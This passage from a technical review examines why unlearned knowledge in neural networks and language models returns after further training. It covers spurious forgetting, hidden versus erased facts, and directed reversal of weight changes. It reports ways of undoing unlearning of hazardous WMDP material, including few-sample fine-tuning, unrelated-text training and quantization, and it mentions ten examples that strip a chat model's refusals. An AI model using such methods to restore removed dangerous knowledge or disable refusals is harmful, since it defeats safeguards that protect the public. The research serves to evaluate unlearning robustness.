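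Edit distance is a crude measure of sentence form, since it also reflects spelling and length. Yoon and colleagues checked it against two other measures. One compares the sequence of parts of speech, and the other compares the branching structure of the sentences. By both measures, the form set was much more similar to the test questions than the topic set was. When the researchers used each of the three measures to choose new relearn sets, every set restored between 60 and 80 per cent of the names.

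This shows that the result does not depend on edit distance, but it does not show which aspect of form matters, because all three measures probably pick out many of the same questions in such uniform data. Varying wording, grammar and task separately would help answer this, for example by asking for the full names of publishers in the words TOFU uses for authors.

### Systems in which the subject matters more

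Knowledge-graph embeddings, a contrasting case, store facts as links between things, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Each thing and each type of link has its own list of numbers, and the model scores this fact by combining the lists for Paris, "is the capital of" and France. Two facts that share a thing are like two questions about the same author, and two facts that share a type of link are like two questions of the same form.

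Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, made such models unlearn some facts and then trained them further on other true facts. The forgotten facts began to return, mainly through the numbers for the things they shared with the new training facts. The numbers for the types of link contributed little.

In this system, the unlearning method removes a fact about Paris by changing the numbers for Paris, which also makes the model less accurate on other facts about Paris. Training on those other facts moves the numbers back towards their old values, and the forgotten fact returns. The training facts can also be new to the model. With an unlearning method called GraphDPO, 68 per cent of the excess recovery remained when the continued training used only facts the model had never seen.

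Facts in a graph can be inferred from one another, so Fazel and colleagues measured this excess against a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten facts. In one set of tests, continued training after GraphDPO raised a score for how highly the model ranked the forgotten facts by 0.079. The same training raised the retrained model's score by 0.035, so more than two-fifths of the apparent recovery was generalisation.

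The subject probably matters more here because unlearning does most of its damage to the numbers for the things being linked. The numbers for a type of link serve every fact of that type, so an unlearning method cannot change them much without ruining many facts it has to keep. In TOFU, unlearning heavily affected phrases that the forgotten answers shared. In both cases, the retraining examples had to use the part of the model that unlearning had changed.

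The subject of the retraining text also seems to matter after unlearning with methods such as RMU, which change the model's internal activity. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested two such methods on the WMDP material. Fine-tuning on a few samples from the forget set, or on closely related text, fully restored the lost knowledge, but fine-tuning on irrelevant text did not. This makes sense if the unlearning displaced the activity only for forget-set text, as RMU is meant to do. Irrelevant text would then hardly activate the damaged part of the computation, so training on it would correct little.

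The retraining text could come from a different field than the lost knowledge. Fine-tuning on biology samples also restored knowledge of computer security, though the two subjects have little in common. This may be because unlearning had pushed the model's activations for both in similar directions, so a correction learned from one also repaired the other.

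## Is the knowledge hidden or erased?

A network that gives a wrong answer may still hold the right one. Suppose a network picks the answer with the highest score, and for the capital of Mongolia it gives Ulaanbaatar 5 points, Lima 2 and Toyota 0. Training on facts about car makers then adds 6 points to Toyota on every question about capitals. The network now answers "Toyota" every time, but the facts are only hidden, because Ulaanbaatar still scores higher than Lima for Mongolia, and Lima still scores higher than the other cities for Peru. Retraining on France lowers Toyota's score for France and, through the shared weights, for Mongolia and Peru too.

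Suppose instead that the training took 4 points from Ulaanbaatar on the Mongolian question and changed the scores for Peru in some unrelated way. The model would then answer Lima for Mongolia, and the right answer for France would not help identify which city had lost points. Such changes overwrite facts one by one, and a few examples about other countries cannot reverse them. In an intermediate case, a change hides one fact and no others, and retraining on other items would not reveal it.

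### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) called a loss of performance "spurious forgetting" if the knowledge remains in place. They trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about the same people, until it answered nearly all the questions correctly. They then taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10 per cent.

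To find out whether the knowledge was gone, the researchers took copies of the model at different stages, retrained each copy on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. For the copy taken after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the held-out half recovered to nearly 100 per cent. For the copy taken at the end of that training, it recovered to 96 per cent. These scores count an answer as correct only if all of it matches, a stricter measure than the one used for the fall to 10 per cent, which counts only the first token (a word or part of a word).

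Zheng and colleagues also reported a case that used far fewer examples than half of the old questions. Training on ten examples made a chat model stop refusing harmful requests, and training on ten examples of refusals brought its refusal rate back from 0 to about 99 per cent. This is weaker evidence of stored knowledge, since refusing is a single habit that ten examples might teach afresh.

They attributed both results to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. This doesn't explain how training on new people causes the loss. Palit and colleagues worked out a mechanism, using a case in which the old facts come back without any retraining on old material.

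### Old facts that return without practice

Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on 4,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the second. Once the transformer had learned all these facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

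The network's recall of B barely changed at first, but its recall of A fell to 12 per cent. By then it had learned only 38 per cent of the new facts. As it learned the rest, it recovered many of the facts about A, although the training included no one from group A. Recall of A then slowly declined again and did not recover. A second version of the network, with the feed-forward layers that ordinary transformers have, went through the same three phases. Its recall of A fell to 53 per cent, rose to 93 and then slowly declined to 75.

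The collapse depended on which halves the new people's answers came from. When they came from both, recall of A and B declined slowly together instead of collapsing.

Even when the first network could recall only 12 per cent of the facts about A, the right answer still ranked first within A's half of the answers for 86 per cent of all the facts about A. Answers from the other half now ranked above nearly all of A's answers, as Toyota had ranked above the capitals, but the network had not confused the people in group A with one another.

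### How new facts move the old ones

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller memory. It multiplies an input k by a weight matrix W₁ to get an internal state h = W₁k, rescales h to a standard length, and uses a second matrix W₂ to turn the result into scores for 32 possible answers. As in the earlier shared-direction calculation, each input has a shared part μ of strength α and a part specific to its fact. Group A, group B and the set of new facts each contain 128 facts. The answers to the new facts again come from B's half of the possible answers.

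Let δⱼ be the error gradient of new fact j, the direction in which moving its internal state would raise its error fastest. Gradient descent on n new facts changes the first matrix at the rate

dW₁/dt = −(1/n) Σ δⱼ kⱼᵀ

An old fact's input k stays the same, so its state moves only because W₁ does:

dh/dt = −(1/n) Σ (kⱼ · k) δⱼ

As before, the overlap kⱼ · k between any two inputs is close to α. Writing δ̄ for the mean error gradient of the new facts, we get

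dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all share the same shift. In the simulation, the approximation was accurate to within 16 per cent until the end of the collapse.

The shift hides A because training on each new fact pushes the network towards B's half of the answers. At first, the network spreads its guesses about unfamiliar people over both halves, but all the right answers are in B's half. Correcting these errors also raises the scores of B's answers for the old facts. When the new answers came from both halves, the old states still moved together nearly as far, but the push towards either half was ten times weaker. A large shift in a network's internal states is therefore not harmful in itself, because the damage depends on which answers the shift favours.

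### Why the shift goes away again

The recovery depends on the rescaling, or normalisation, which leaves less room for the part specific to each fact as the shared part grows. Call the length of the shift s and the length of the specific part σ. Let u measure how strongly the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the network's current predictions, and let v measure the same for the specific parts. With d units in the state, the overall advantage of the right answers is

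M = √d × (su + σv) / √(s² + σ²)

Training lengthens the shift when that would increase M and shortens it when it would not. The rate is α × dM/ds, which works out as

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σu − sv) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

At the start, u is positive because moving towards B's half improves the guesses about the new people, so the shift begins to grow. Once the guesses have moved to the correct half, the shared direction can't help choose among the answers within that half, and u falls to nearly zero. From then on, what happens depends on the sign of v.

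At first v is negative because the specific parts point to wrong answers. A longer shift masks them and reduces the error, so training keeps lengthening it. Once the network has learned the individual facts, v becomes positive. The shift then starts to mask right answers, so training shortens it. The old facts share the same shift, so they become readable again too.

Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αu, and nothing pulls the shift back. In the simulation without normalisation, group A collapsed and never recovered. Recovery is incomplete even with normalisation, because the pull fades as the errors on the new facts vanish. The second matrix also keeps some of its bias towards the new answers.

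The slow final decline comes from the small overlaps that the approximation leaves out. These overlaps differ between pairs of facts, so they push each old state in its own direction, and no term in the equations pushes it back. When the network got a fact about A wrong late in training, it gave the answer for the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer for a random new fact.

If this account is right, the recovery should begin when the network has learned enough of the new facts, however many steps that takes. Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size in the first transformer, which moved the lowest point of recall from step 34 to step 100. In every case, the network had learned between 36 and 44 per cent of the new facts by that point. When there were fewer new people to learn, the lowest point came after the network had learned a larger share of them. The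 small memory behaved the same way, and its shift still peaked when v turned positive.

### Removing the shift by hand

If the common shift causes the collapse, removing it should restore the old facts. For each attribute in the transformer, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in each answer's score across the people in group A, then subtracted that average from each person's scores. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the version with feed-forward layers, recall at its lowest point rose from 53 to 99 per cent.

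The researchers then tracked 422 facts from a standard collection in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. In separate runs, they taught it about invented people, whose details were unrelated to their names, and about real products and their manufacturers. The 422 facts were phrased in too many different ways for a simple average of the model's internal states to work, so this time the researchers edited the weights.

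The change that training makes to a weight matrix can be split into simple pieces, each responding to one input direction and pushing the output along one direction. The largest is the top singular direction of the change. In the small memory, such a piece produces the common shift by responding to μ and pushing the output along −δ̄. Palit and colleagues removed the largest piece from the change in each of 112 matrices or, as a control, a random piece of the same size. The model recalled 87 per cent of the old facts before fine-tuning.

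| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled, no edit | Random direction removed | Top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 55% | 79% |

Removing the top direction restored most of the lost facts, although that direction made up only about 15 per cent of the squared size of a typical change. Removing the random direction had no effect. Removing the top direction also made the model lose some of its new knowledge. After 400 steps, recall of the invented people's details fell from 90 to 40 per cent.

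To test whether the edit had simply returned the model to an earlier stage of training, the researchers compared the edited and unedited models when both knew equally many of the new facts. When both knew 34 per cent of the real products, the edited model recalled 88 per cent of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73 per cent. No stage of ordinary training matched the edited model on both old and new facts.

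Further training brought back some old facts in the runs with invented people, but not in those with real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shared direction stays useful for products because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so training never removes the shift. But they tested only one pretrained model, and they acknowledge that the two sets of new facts differ in other ways. The evidence that the shift is a cause of the collapse is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

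### Hidden and overwritten facts in one network

The edits also give a rough estimate of how much of a loss is hidden. After about 1,000 steps, the small memory recalled 55 per cent of the facts about A, and removing the shared part of the change raised this to 91 per cent, so 36 of the 45 points lost were hidden. In OLMo after 400 steps on invented people, the edit recovered 32 of the 49 points lost. Some of the rest may also be hidden, because the edit removes only one direction from each matrix, and that direction may no longer be the one that hides the old facts. In the small memory, the top direction matched μ almost perfectly during the collapse but hardly at all by step 200.

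The proportion also differs between groups of facts. The shift favours B's half of the answers, so it does little damage to the facts about B. But those facts use the same answers as the new facts, which makes them vulnerable to the slow, specific changes. Subtracting the common shift barely helped them.

Palit and colleagues also tried something close to retraining on a few items. While the small memory learned the new facts, they replayed 16 of the 128 facts about A and tested it on the others. At the lowest point, recall of the others was 50 per cent with replay, compared with 17 per cent without it. By the end of training, the figures were 62 and 54 per cent. Replaying a few old examples mostly reduced the shared damage and had little effect on the specific damage.

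Replaying a single fact had almost no effect, even though the shared-direction calculation implies that one retrained example should remove half of a purely shared error when α is 0.5, as it is here. The difference arose because training on the new facts continued during the replay and kept increasing the shift. The network also soon answered the one old fact correctly through its specific part, after which replaying that fact no longer counteracted the shift. Ordinary relearning doesn't include this competing training, so a single example might have more effect there.

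### From new learning to deliberate unlearning

In all these experiments, a network lost facts while learning something else. Deliberate unlearning trains on the facts it is meant to remove, so it acts on each of them directly. Extending the mechanism to unlearning is therefore an inference, though the same equations give some reason to expect it to hold. When a network trains on n facts together, each fact's own error enters the network's state with a weight of 1/n, while the part the errors share enters with a weight of α. For 400 facts and an α of 0.5, the shared part has 200 times the weight of each fact's own error.

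If the errors on the forget set largely agree, unlearning should hide the facts together well before it overwrites them one by one, so a developer who stops as soon as the model fails the test would stop too early. The results of Xiao and colleagues are consistent with this, since retraining reversed the changes along the dominant directions first.

Measurements inside unlearned models give more direct evidence. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal states for the same inputs before and after unlearning, in five languages. The two sets of states were nearly the same through the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger difference for Chinese, and then diverged sharply. Unlearning seems to have left the early processing of the question intact and changed how the later layers turned it into an answer.

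*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a related argument using information theory. It divides a model into a backbone, which produces the internal states, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a piece of knowledge can remove almost all information about it from the outputs, but the amount left in the internal states depends only on the backbone. A model's failure to output the knowledge therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased. A method that changes the backbone could still erase it, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model retains it.

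### When retraining fails even on the lost items

Xu and colleagues ran such experiments on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. They made it unlearn a forget set of arXiv abstracts and computer code in 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent, then retrained it briefly on the whole set. To measure the internal damage, they found the two directions in each layer along which the original model's activity varied most. They then measured how far the average activity had moved in the plane of those directions and averaged that distance over the layers. The original model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9 per cent.

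| Learning rate for unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Internal shift | Accuracy after relearning | Remaining shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

The second and third models both did very badly after unlearning, and testing their answers would not have revealed how different they were. Measuring the internal shift revealed the difference before any relearning. But the third model's unlearning was not successful, because its accuracy on the retain set also fell from 65.5 per cent to zero and stayed below 2 per cent after relearning. The model had lost the ability to process this kind of text at all, and brief training could not rebuild it.

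A large average shift predicts poor recovery here, whereas in Palit and colleagues' networks the shift shared across items was the reversible part of the damage. Both findings can be true if the high learning rate caused severe damage of every kind and the average shift grew with it. Because the measure averages over items, it could miss overwriting of individual facts if those changes point in different directions and cancel out.

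Other results from Xu and colleagues show that the measure is hard to compare across methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one run of gradient ascent produced a shift of 2.6 and reduced accuracy to 0.0 per cent, and relearning brought it back to 77.2 per cent. A run with NPO produced a smaller shift, 1.3, and left accuracy at 20.6 per cent, but relearning raised it only to 43.6 per cent. The researchers limit the prediction to a fixed relearning procedure.

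### Forget set, retain set or unrelated text?

Relearning on the whole forget set measures savings rather than spillover. Xu and colleagues also tried retraining on smaller amounts and other kinds of text. They started with a Yi-6B model after gradient ascent had reduced its accuracy on the forget set to zero. The table gives its accuracy on that set after each kind of retraining.

| Amount of text, relative to the forget set | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
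|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Retraining on a tenth of the forget set raised accuracy to 67.3 per cent. Even if the model got everything in that tenth right, its accuracy on the other nine-tenths must have been at least 63.6 per cent, so most of the recovery was on material it had not been retrained on. Retraining on text from the retain set eventually worked almost as well, but it took much more text.

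It is less clear what the model recovered. Gradient ascent at a slightly lower learning rate had cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent, so this model had probably lost much of its general ability too. Scoring well on abstracts and code depends heavily on knowing English and programming, and training on any ordinary text may help restore that knowledge. The comparison does not include a model that was never trained on the forget set, so it does not show how much of the recovery was memory of particular documents.

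Hidden knowledge can seem erased because no prompt an evaluator tries brings it out. In the same model, rewording the inputs, adding a standard jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards) or supplying five examples from the forget set left accuracy at 0.03 per cent or below. So did storing the weights less precisely, which has exposed unlearned material in other models. But relearning raised accuracy to 78.2 per cent.

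In one setting, Xu and colleagues found a targeted loss of knowledge that retraining on retained or unrelated text barely reversed. But they did not retrain those models on the forget set.

### Five images of an aeroplane

Training an image classifier takes little enough compute that researchers can add the missing control, a model that never saw the forgotten data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used several methods to make a classifier forget one of the ten classes in a standard set of small photographs. They also trained ten classifiers from scratch without that class, to distinguish leftover memory from the normal variation between networks.

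A simple proof shows that a model's outputs cannot settle whether knowledge is hidden or erased. The last layer of a classifier is usually unaffected by changes to its input along some directions. Suppose a classifier was trained without images of aeroplanes, and we add a fixed vector along one of those directions to the last layer's input whenever the image shows an aeroplane. The classifier's answers stay the same, but anyone who inspects that input can now pick out the aeroplanes.

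Real unlearned classifiers also differed internally from the retrained ones. On a scale where 1 means two networks arrange the forgotten images identically, the retrained classifiers averaged 0.80 against one another, while the original classifier scored 0.58 against them. A method called selective synaptic dampening (SSD) stopped the classifier from recognising the class at all, but raised that score only to 0.60.

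Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifiers on five images of the forgotten class and counted how many passes they needed to recognise at least 90 per cent of new images of that class. In a separate test, a linear probe, they kept the internal states fixed and trained a new final layer on the full set of photographs. The last column gives the share of images from the forgotten class that this layer recognised.

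| Classifier | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% | 45% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% | 70% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% | 70% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% | 46% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not reached | 75% |

The two tests give the same result for SSD and for POUR-D, a method designed to change the internal states. Both classifiers recovered the class faster than networks that had never seen it, and stayed good at the other classes. This is fairly convincing evidence that some information about the class remained, though it comes from only three runs of each method.

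The tests give conflicting results for the last two methods. After SCRUB, the classifier recovered the class fastest by far, but by then it got every image from the other classes wrong. A classifier that labelled every image an aeroplane would produce the same result, so the fast recovery is weak evidence that the network still remembered the class. The probe found no more trace of the class after SCRUB than in a network that had never seen it.

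After unlearning with Amnesiac, the probe recovered more of the forgotten class than in any other row of the table, yet retraining on five images never brought the class back. The probe's new layer was trained on thousands of images of the class, so it could use information that five images were too few to recover. The relearning test alone would have suggested that Amnesiac had erased the class, while the probe alone would have suggested that the class was easy to recover.

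## Why can training on unrelated material bring knowledge back?

Training sometimes brings lost knowledge back even when the new material has a different subject and sentence form. The first explanation, from Harvey and Stone, relies only on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, but the improvement it predicts is small and usually brief. The large recoveries in unlearned models need a further explanation. The unlearning may be so shallow that almost any small change to the weights undoes it, or the unrelated material may rely on some of the same features as the lost knowledge, so that training on it moves the weights back toward their values before unlearning.

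### A step towards somewhere else

Suppose a network has learned a task and its weights are at point A in weight space. A disturbance moves the weights a distance r in a random direction, to point B. Training on an unrelated task then moves them in a straight line from B towards C, a set of weights that solves the new task and lies at a distance d from A. Harvey and Stone asked how often the first step from B also brings the weights closer to A.

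The first step from B toward C always leads closer to A if C is inside the sphere. If C is outside, the first step leads closer to A unless B is on the part of the sphere that faces C. In a plane, with C five times as far from A as B is, that part covers 44 per cent of the circle, so the first step leads closer to A 56 per cent of the time. With more dimensions, the part facing C makes up a much smaller share of the sphere.

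A simple approximation gives the probability. Let v be the disturbance and c the displacement from A to C. The first step leads closer to A if the cosine of the angle between v and c is less than r/d. In n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Therefore

probability of moving closer ≈ Φ(√n × r/d)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For n = 100 and d/r = 5, this is Φ(2), or about 0.98.

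This works because moving towards any point chosen without regard to the disturbance shrinks the disturbance. After a fraction t of the journey, the network's displacement from A is

(1 − t)v + tc

Suppose again that d is 5r, and that v and c are at right angles, as two random directions in a large space nearly are. When the network has moved one per cent of the way to C, the old disturbance has shrunk to 0.99r and the new displacement is 0.05r. Together they put the network 0.991r from A, slightly closer than before.

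An improvement is almost certain in a large network, but the same calculation shows that it is tiny and that further training more than reverses it. The network comes closest to A about 4 per cent of the way to C, where it is 0.98r from A. By 8 per cent of the way it is as far from A as when it started, and if it reaches C it will be five times as far away.

### What happened in 380 runs

Harvey and Stone tested the prediction on the 1987 network, with 100 random pairs as task A. They disturbed the trained network either by teaching it five new pairs or by adding random noise of about the same length. They then trained it on another five new pairs for 50 passes, and repeated the experiment 380 times with each kind of disturbance.

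After new learning, 63.4 per cent of the runs had improved on task A by the end of the first pass, but the share dropped below half after the fifth. After random noise, the share was 65.3 per cent by the end of the first pass and stayed above half throughout. The runs were not fully independent, because they all began with the same trained network and reused 20 sets of new pairs. Harvey and Stone counted only how many runs improved, not by how much.

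These shares are well below what the geometry predicts. The network had 2,110 weights and biases, and learning five new pairs moved it only about as far from A as the noise did. With d roughly equal to r, the formula predicts that nearly every run will improve.

Harvey and Stone gave four reasons for the shortfall. First, the error surface is irregular, so training does not follow a straight line. Second, new learning does not disturb the weights in a random direction. Third, the disturbance may be confined to fewer dimensions than the whole weight space. Fourth, many different sets of weights solve the new task, and training may lead to whichever is nearest, so C depends on where the network starts.

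The last reason probably matters a great deal. With ten output units, five pairs fix only 50 output values, so in a linear approximation training on them can change the weights in at most 50 of the 2,110 dimensions and leaves the rest of the disturbance unchanged. Applying the formula within those 50 dimensions lowers the predicted share for the noise experiment to roughly 86 per cent. That is still too high, but it removes a good part of the discrepancy.

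Hinton suggested another possibility to Harvey and Stone, in which no memory returns. Training on the new pairs might pull all the network's outputs towards the middle of their range. If a damaged network gives 0.9 where the answer should be 0, moving that output to 0.5 cuts the squared error from 0.81 to 0.25, although the network still doesn't know the answer. A network that had never learned task A could improve in the same way, so the experiment needed such a network as a control.

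### Unrelated material need not be new

Stone and Jupp describe the mechanism behind the recovery in this experiment as unrelated to the one they analysed. New items help less on average than relearned items because they generally don't have a solution at the network's old weights, while relearned items do.

A single item shows where the boundary lies. Take a linear unit and an input x of length 1. Let e₀ be the error the undamaged network would have made on this item, and v · x the error that the damage added. Fitting the item replaces a displacement of v · x along x with one of −e₀, so the network ends up closer to its old weights if

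|e₀| < |v · x|

For an item the network had learned perfectly, e₀ is zero, so fitting it can only help. e₀ is usually large for an unfamiliar fact, but it is near zero for anything the undamaged network did well, whatever the subject. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on familiar material can therefore work much like relearning, as long as the unlearning changed the model's performance on that material at least slightly.

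Experiments on image classifiers support this. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made a network unlearn 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes, then trained it further on the photographs it was supposed to keep. For several unlearning methods, including SCRUB, this further training raised accuracy on the forgotten photographs from about 50 per cent to nearly 100. A network never trained on those photographs stayed at about 50 per cent after the same further training, so generalisation does not explain the gain.

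They also replaced the retained photographs with similar ones the network had never seen. The forgotten photographs then recovered somewhat less, as Stone and Jupp's result would suggest. The retained photographs were related in subject to the forgotten ones, since they included thousands of other aeroplanes. Still, the comparison shows that recovery depends partly on whether the network had learned the retraining photographs before.

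### Clauses that researchers can read from the weights

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (February 2026), Kodama and colleagues studied networks so small that they could find each piece of knowledge in the weights. The inputs were variables that could be true or false, and the network had to determine whether they satisfied a formula such as

(x₆ and x₁₅ and x₁₁ and x₁₀) or (x₉ and x₃ and x₀ and x₇) or …

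Each bracket is a clause, and the right answer is yes if all the variables in at least one clause are true. In a trained network, some units in the middle layer have large positive weights from the variables of particular clauses and push the output towards yes. Other units suppress false alarms caused by stray variables.

The researchers treated each clause as a fact and tried to erase one or two of them in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. The second was to train a copy of the network further on the unwanted clause, then subtract the resulting weight change, called a task vector, from the original network's weights. The third was distillation, in which a new network with random initial weights learned to imitate the original on examples that left out the unwanted clause. They chose the settings so that the network recognised no examples of the erased clause but still recognised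 examples of the other clauses.

They then retrained each network on the other clauses alone. They counted a run as a recovery if the network recognised at least 80 per cent of the examples of the erased clause within 60 passes.

| Erasure method | Recovered, no shared variables | Median passes | Recovered, shared variables | Median passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 37 | 83% | 25 |
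| Task vector | 83% | 14 | 100% | 6 |
| Distillation | 0% | – | 6% | 59 |

Recovery was more common and faster when the clauses shared variables, but it also occurred when they shared none. Training on one clause can still affect another clause's weights because the examples that satisfy the first clause also contain true variables from outside it.

The distilled network is roughly a never-learned control, since it never trained on examples of the missing clause. It did not recover the clause, which suggests that the other two methods had not fully removed it. Those methods had hardly changed the pattern of weights that encoded the clause. The cosine between the original and edited patterns was at least 0.98 on average, compared with close to zero after distillation.

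However, the criterion for recovery counts only correct yes answers, so a network that had become more inclined to answer yes to everything could also meet it. Kodama and colleagues measured false alarms but did not include them in the definition of recovery.

### Any small change, or a directed reversal?

Kodama and colleagues proposed two explanations. In the first, shallow erasure, the weights stay so close to their old values that even a random-looking change may make the clause recognisable again. In the second, directed reversal, the clause shares features with other clauses, so improving the network's performance on those clauses restores the shared features and moves the weights back towards their original values.

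To distinguish between them, the researchers looked at the weights that connect one clause's variables to one middle unit. They compared two changes in these weights: d₀, the difference that the erasure had made, and d_f, the change during retraining. They then calculated

parallel fraction = length of the part of d_f parallel to d₀ / length of d_f

Suppose the erasure lowered each of a clause's four weights by 0.5. If retraining raises each weight by 0.2, the parallel fraction is 1. If it changes them by 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0, the fraction is 0.41. Random changes would give an average fraction of about 0.42 for clauses with four variables and 0.29 for clauses with eight, the smallest and largest clauses in the experiment.

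After task-vector erasure, the average fraction for retraining on unrelated clauses was between 0.96 and 1.00. After gradient ascent, it was 0.98 or 0.99 for the erased clause but as low as 0.77 for some weights belonging to other clauses. Kodama and colleagues concluded that random drift does not explain the recovery well and that the results favour directed reversal.

The test gives good evidence against random drift but weaker evidence for reversal, because the fraction does not depend on the sign of the change. Lowering all four weights by another 0.2 would also score 1, even though it would continue the erasure. The variables in a clause also play identical roles, so almost any training is likely to change their weights by similar amounts, making the two changes parallel whether or not the second reversed the first. The return of the clause suggests that the weights did move back, but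 a signed comparison across the whole network would have been more convincing.

The two explanations can both be true, since an erasure can be shallow and its reversal directed. Gradient ascent and task vectors made only small changes to the weights, and retraining may have reversed those changes in a particular direction.

### Which explanation fits language models?

The signed comparison comes from work on language models. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn the dangerous material in WMDP, then fine-tuned it separately on six unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, sorting news stories and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They also tested ILU, which adds a penalty during unlearning to make the result less sensitive to later fine-tuning. The table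 shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, averaged over the six tasks and three points during fine-tuning.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | During unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 63% |
| RMU | 32% | 58% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% |

The same fine-tuning did not improve the original model's answers, so it probably did not teach the unlearned models any biology. After NPO, the cosine between the weight changes from unlearning and those from the later fine-tuning was −0.41. Two random directions in 7 billion dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001 in magnitude. The fine-tuning therefore partly reversed the weight changes from unlearning. With ILU, the cosine was 0.09 and the knowledge stayed lost.

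This is the clearest evidence for directed reversal in a language model, but it is only a correlation. A cosine of −0.41 means that just 17 per cent of the squared length of the fine-tuning change lay along the line of the unlearning. Wang and colleagues give the cosines for NPO, but RMU showed the larger recovery on these questions. NPO can be just as fragile with other material. After a model had used it to unlearn some BBC news stories, fine-tuning on puzzles about what pronouns refer to raised the model's score for reciting the stories from 2.5 to 57.3, close to the 58.4 it had scored before unlearning.

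A random change to a model's weights would be a very inefficient way to reverse unlearning. In a model with 3 billion weights, a random change of the same magnitude as the unlearning change would typically undo or extend it by only about one part in 55,000. But a random change could still restore knowledge by disrupting a fragile arrangement that was hiding it. Two results suggest that the hiding can be fragile. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the unlearned information. Training on lorem ipsum also partly recovered facts about Harry Potter.

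*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that storing an unlearned model's weights less precisely can restore its knowledge, and attributed this to the small size of the unlearning changes. *QUAIL* (2026) explains how rounding can erase such changes. If the rounding step is 0.1 and unlearning has changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, both values round to 0.5. For weights spread evenly between steps, a change one-tenth the size of the step disappears nine times out of ten. Because rounding can undo the unlearning changes directly, this result doesn't show that any small change to the weights would restore the knowledge.

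Rounding shows that the unlearning was shallow. But it removes the difference between the original and unlearned weights, so it is a kind of reversal rather than a random change. It also cannot explain every recovery through training, since rounding did not bring back the forgotten photographs in Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that knowledge returned more easily when unlearning had left the weights close to their original values. They also mixed the weights of the original classifier with those of one unlearned by SCRUB, in various proportions, and found no barrier of poor performance between the two. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) likewise reports that many unlearned models lie in connected regions where performance on retained and forgotten material changes smoothly. The weights can return easily when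 they are close to their original values and no barrier lies between, but something in the new training still has to move them in that direction.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, give a reason why some training data would provide that push and other data would not. Fine-tuning cannot move a weight whose input is inactive for the fine-tuning data, so any change that unlearning made to that weight survives. In 30 unlearned language models, the distance that unlearning had moved the weights correlated only weakly with how much knowledge later returned (rank correlation −0.36). A score of how much unlearning had targeted weights that matter more for forgotten than for retained material correlated more strongly (−0.78). This suggests that shallowness alone does not explain recovery, because distance should then have been the better predictor.

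The content of the retraining text also matters more than it would if any small change to the model were enough. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment with invented authors, retraining on questions of the right form restored the names, while retraining on other questions about the same authors did not. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a small amount of unrelated text restored almost nothing, but a large amount restored a good deal. This would be expected if unrelated text slowly restores only the general features it shares with the lost material.

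*Reawakening knowledge* (2024) reports a similar effect without deliberate unlearning. Language models trained on documents in a fixed, repeating order began to recover a forgotten document before training reached it again. Random changes to the weights would not explain why the recovery came at that point in the cycle.

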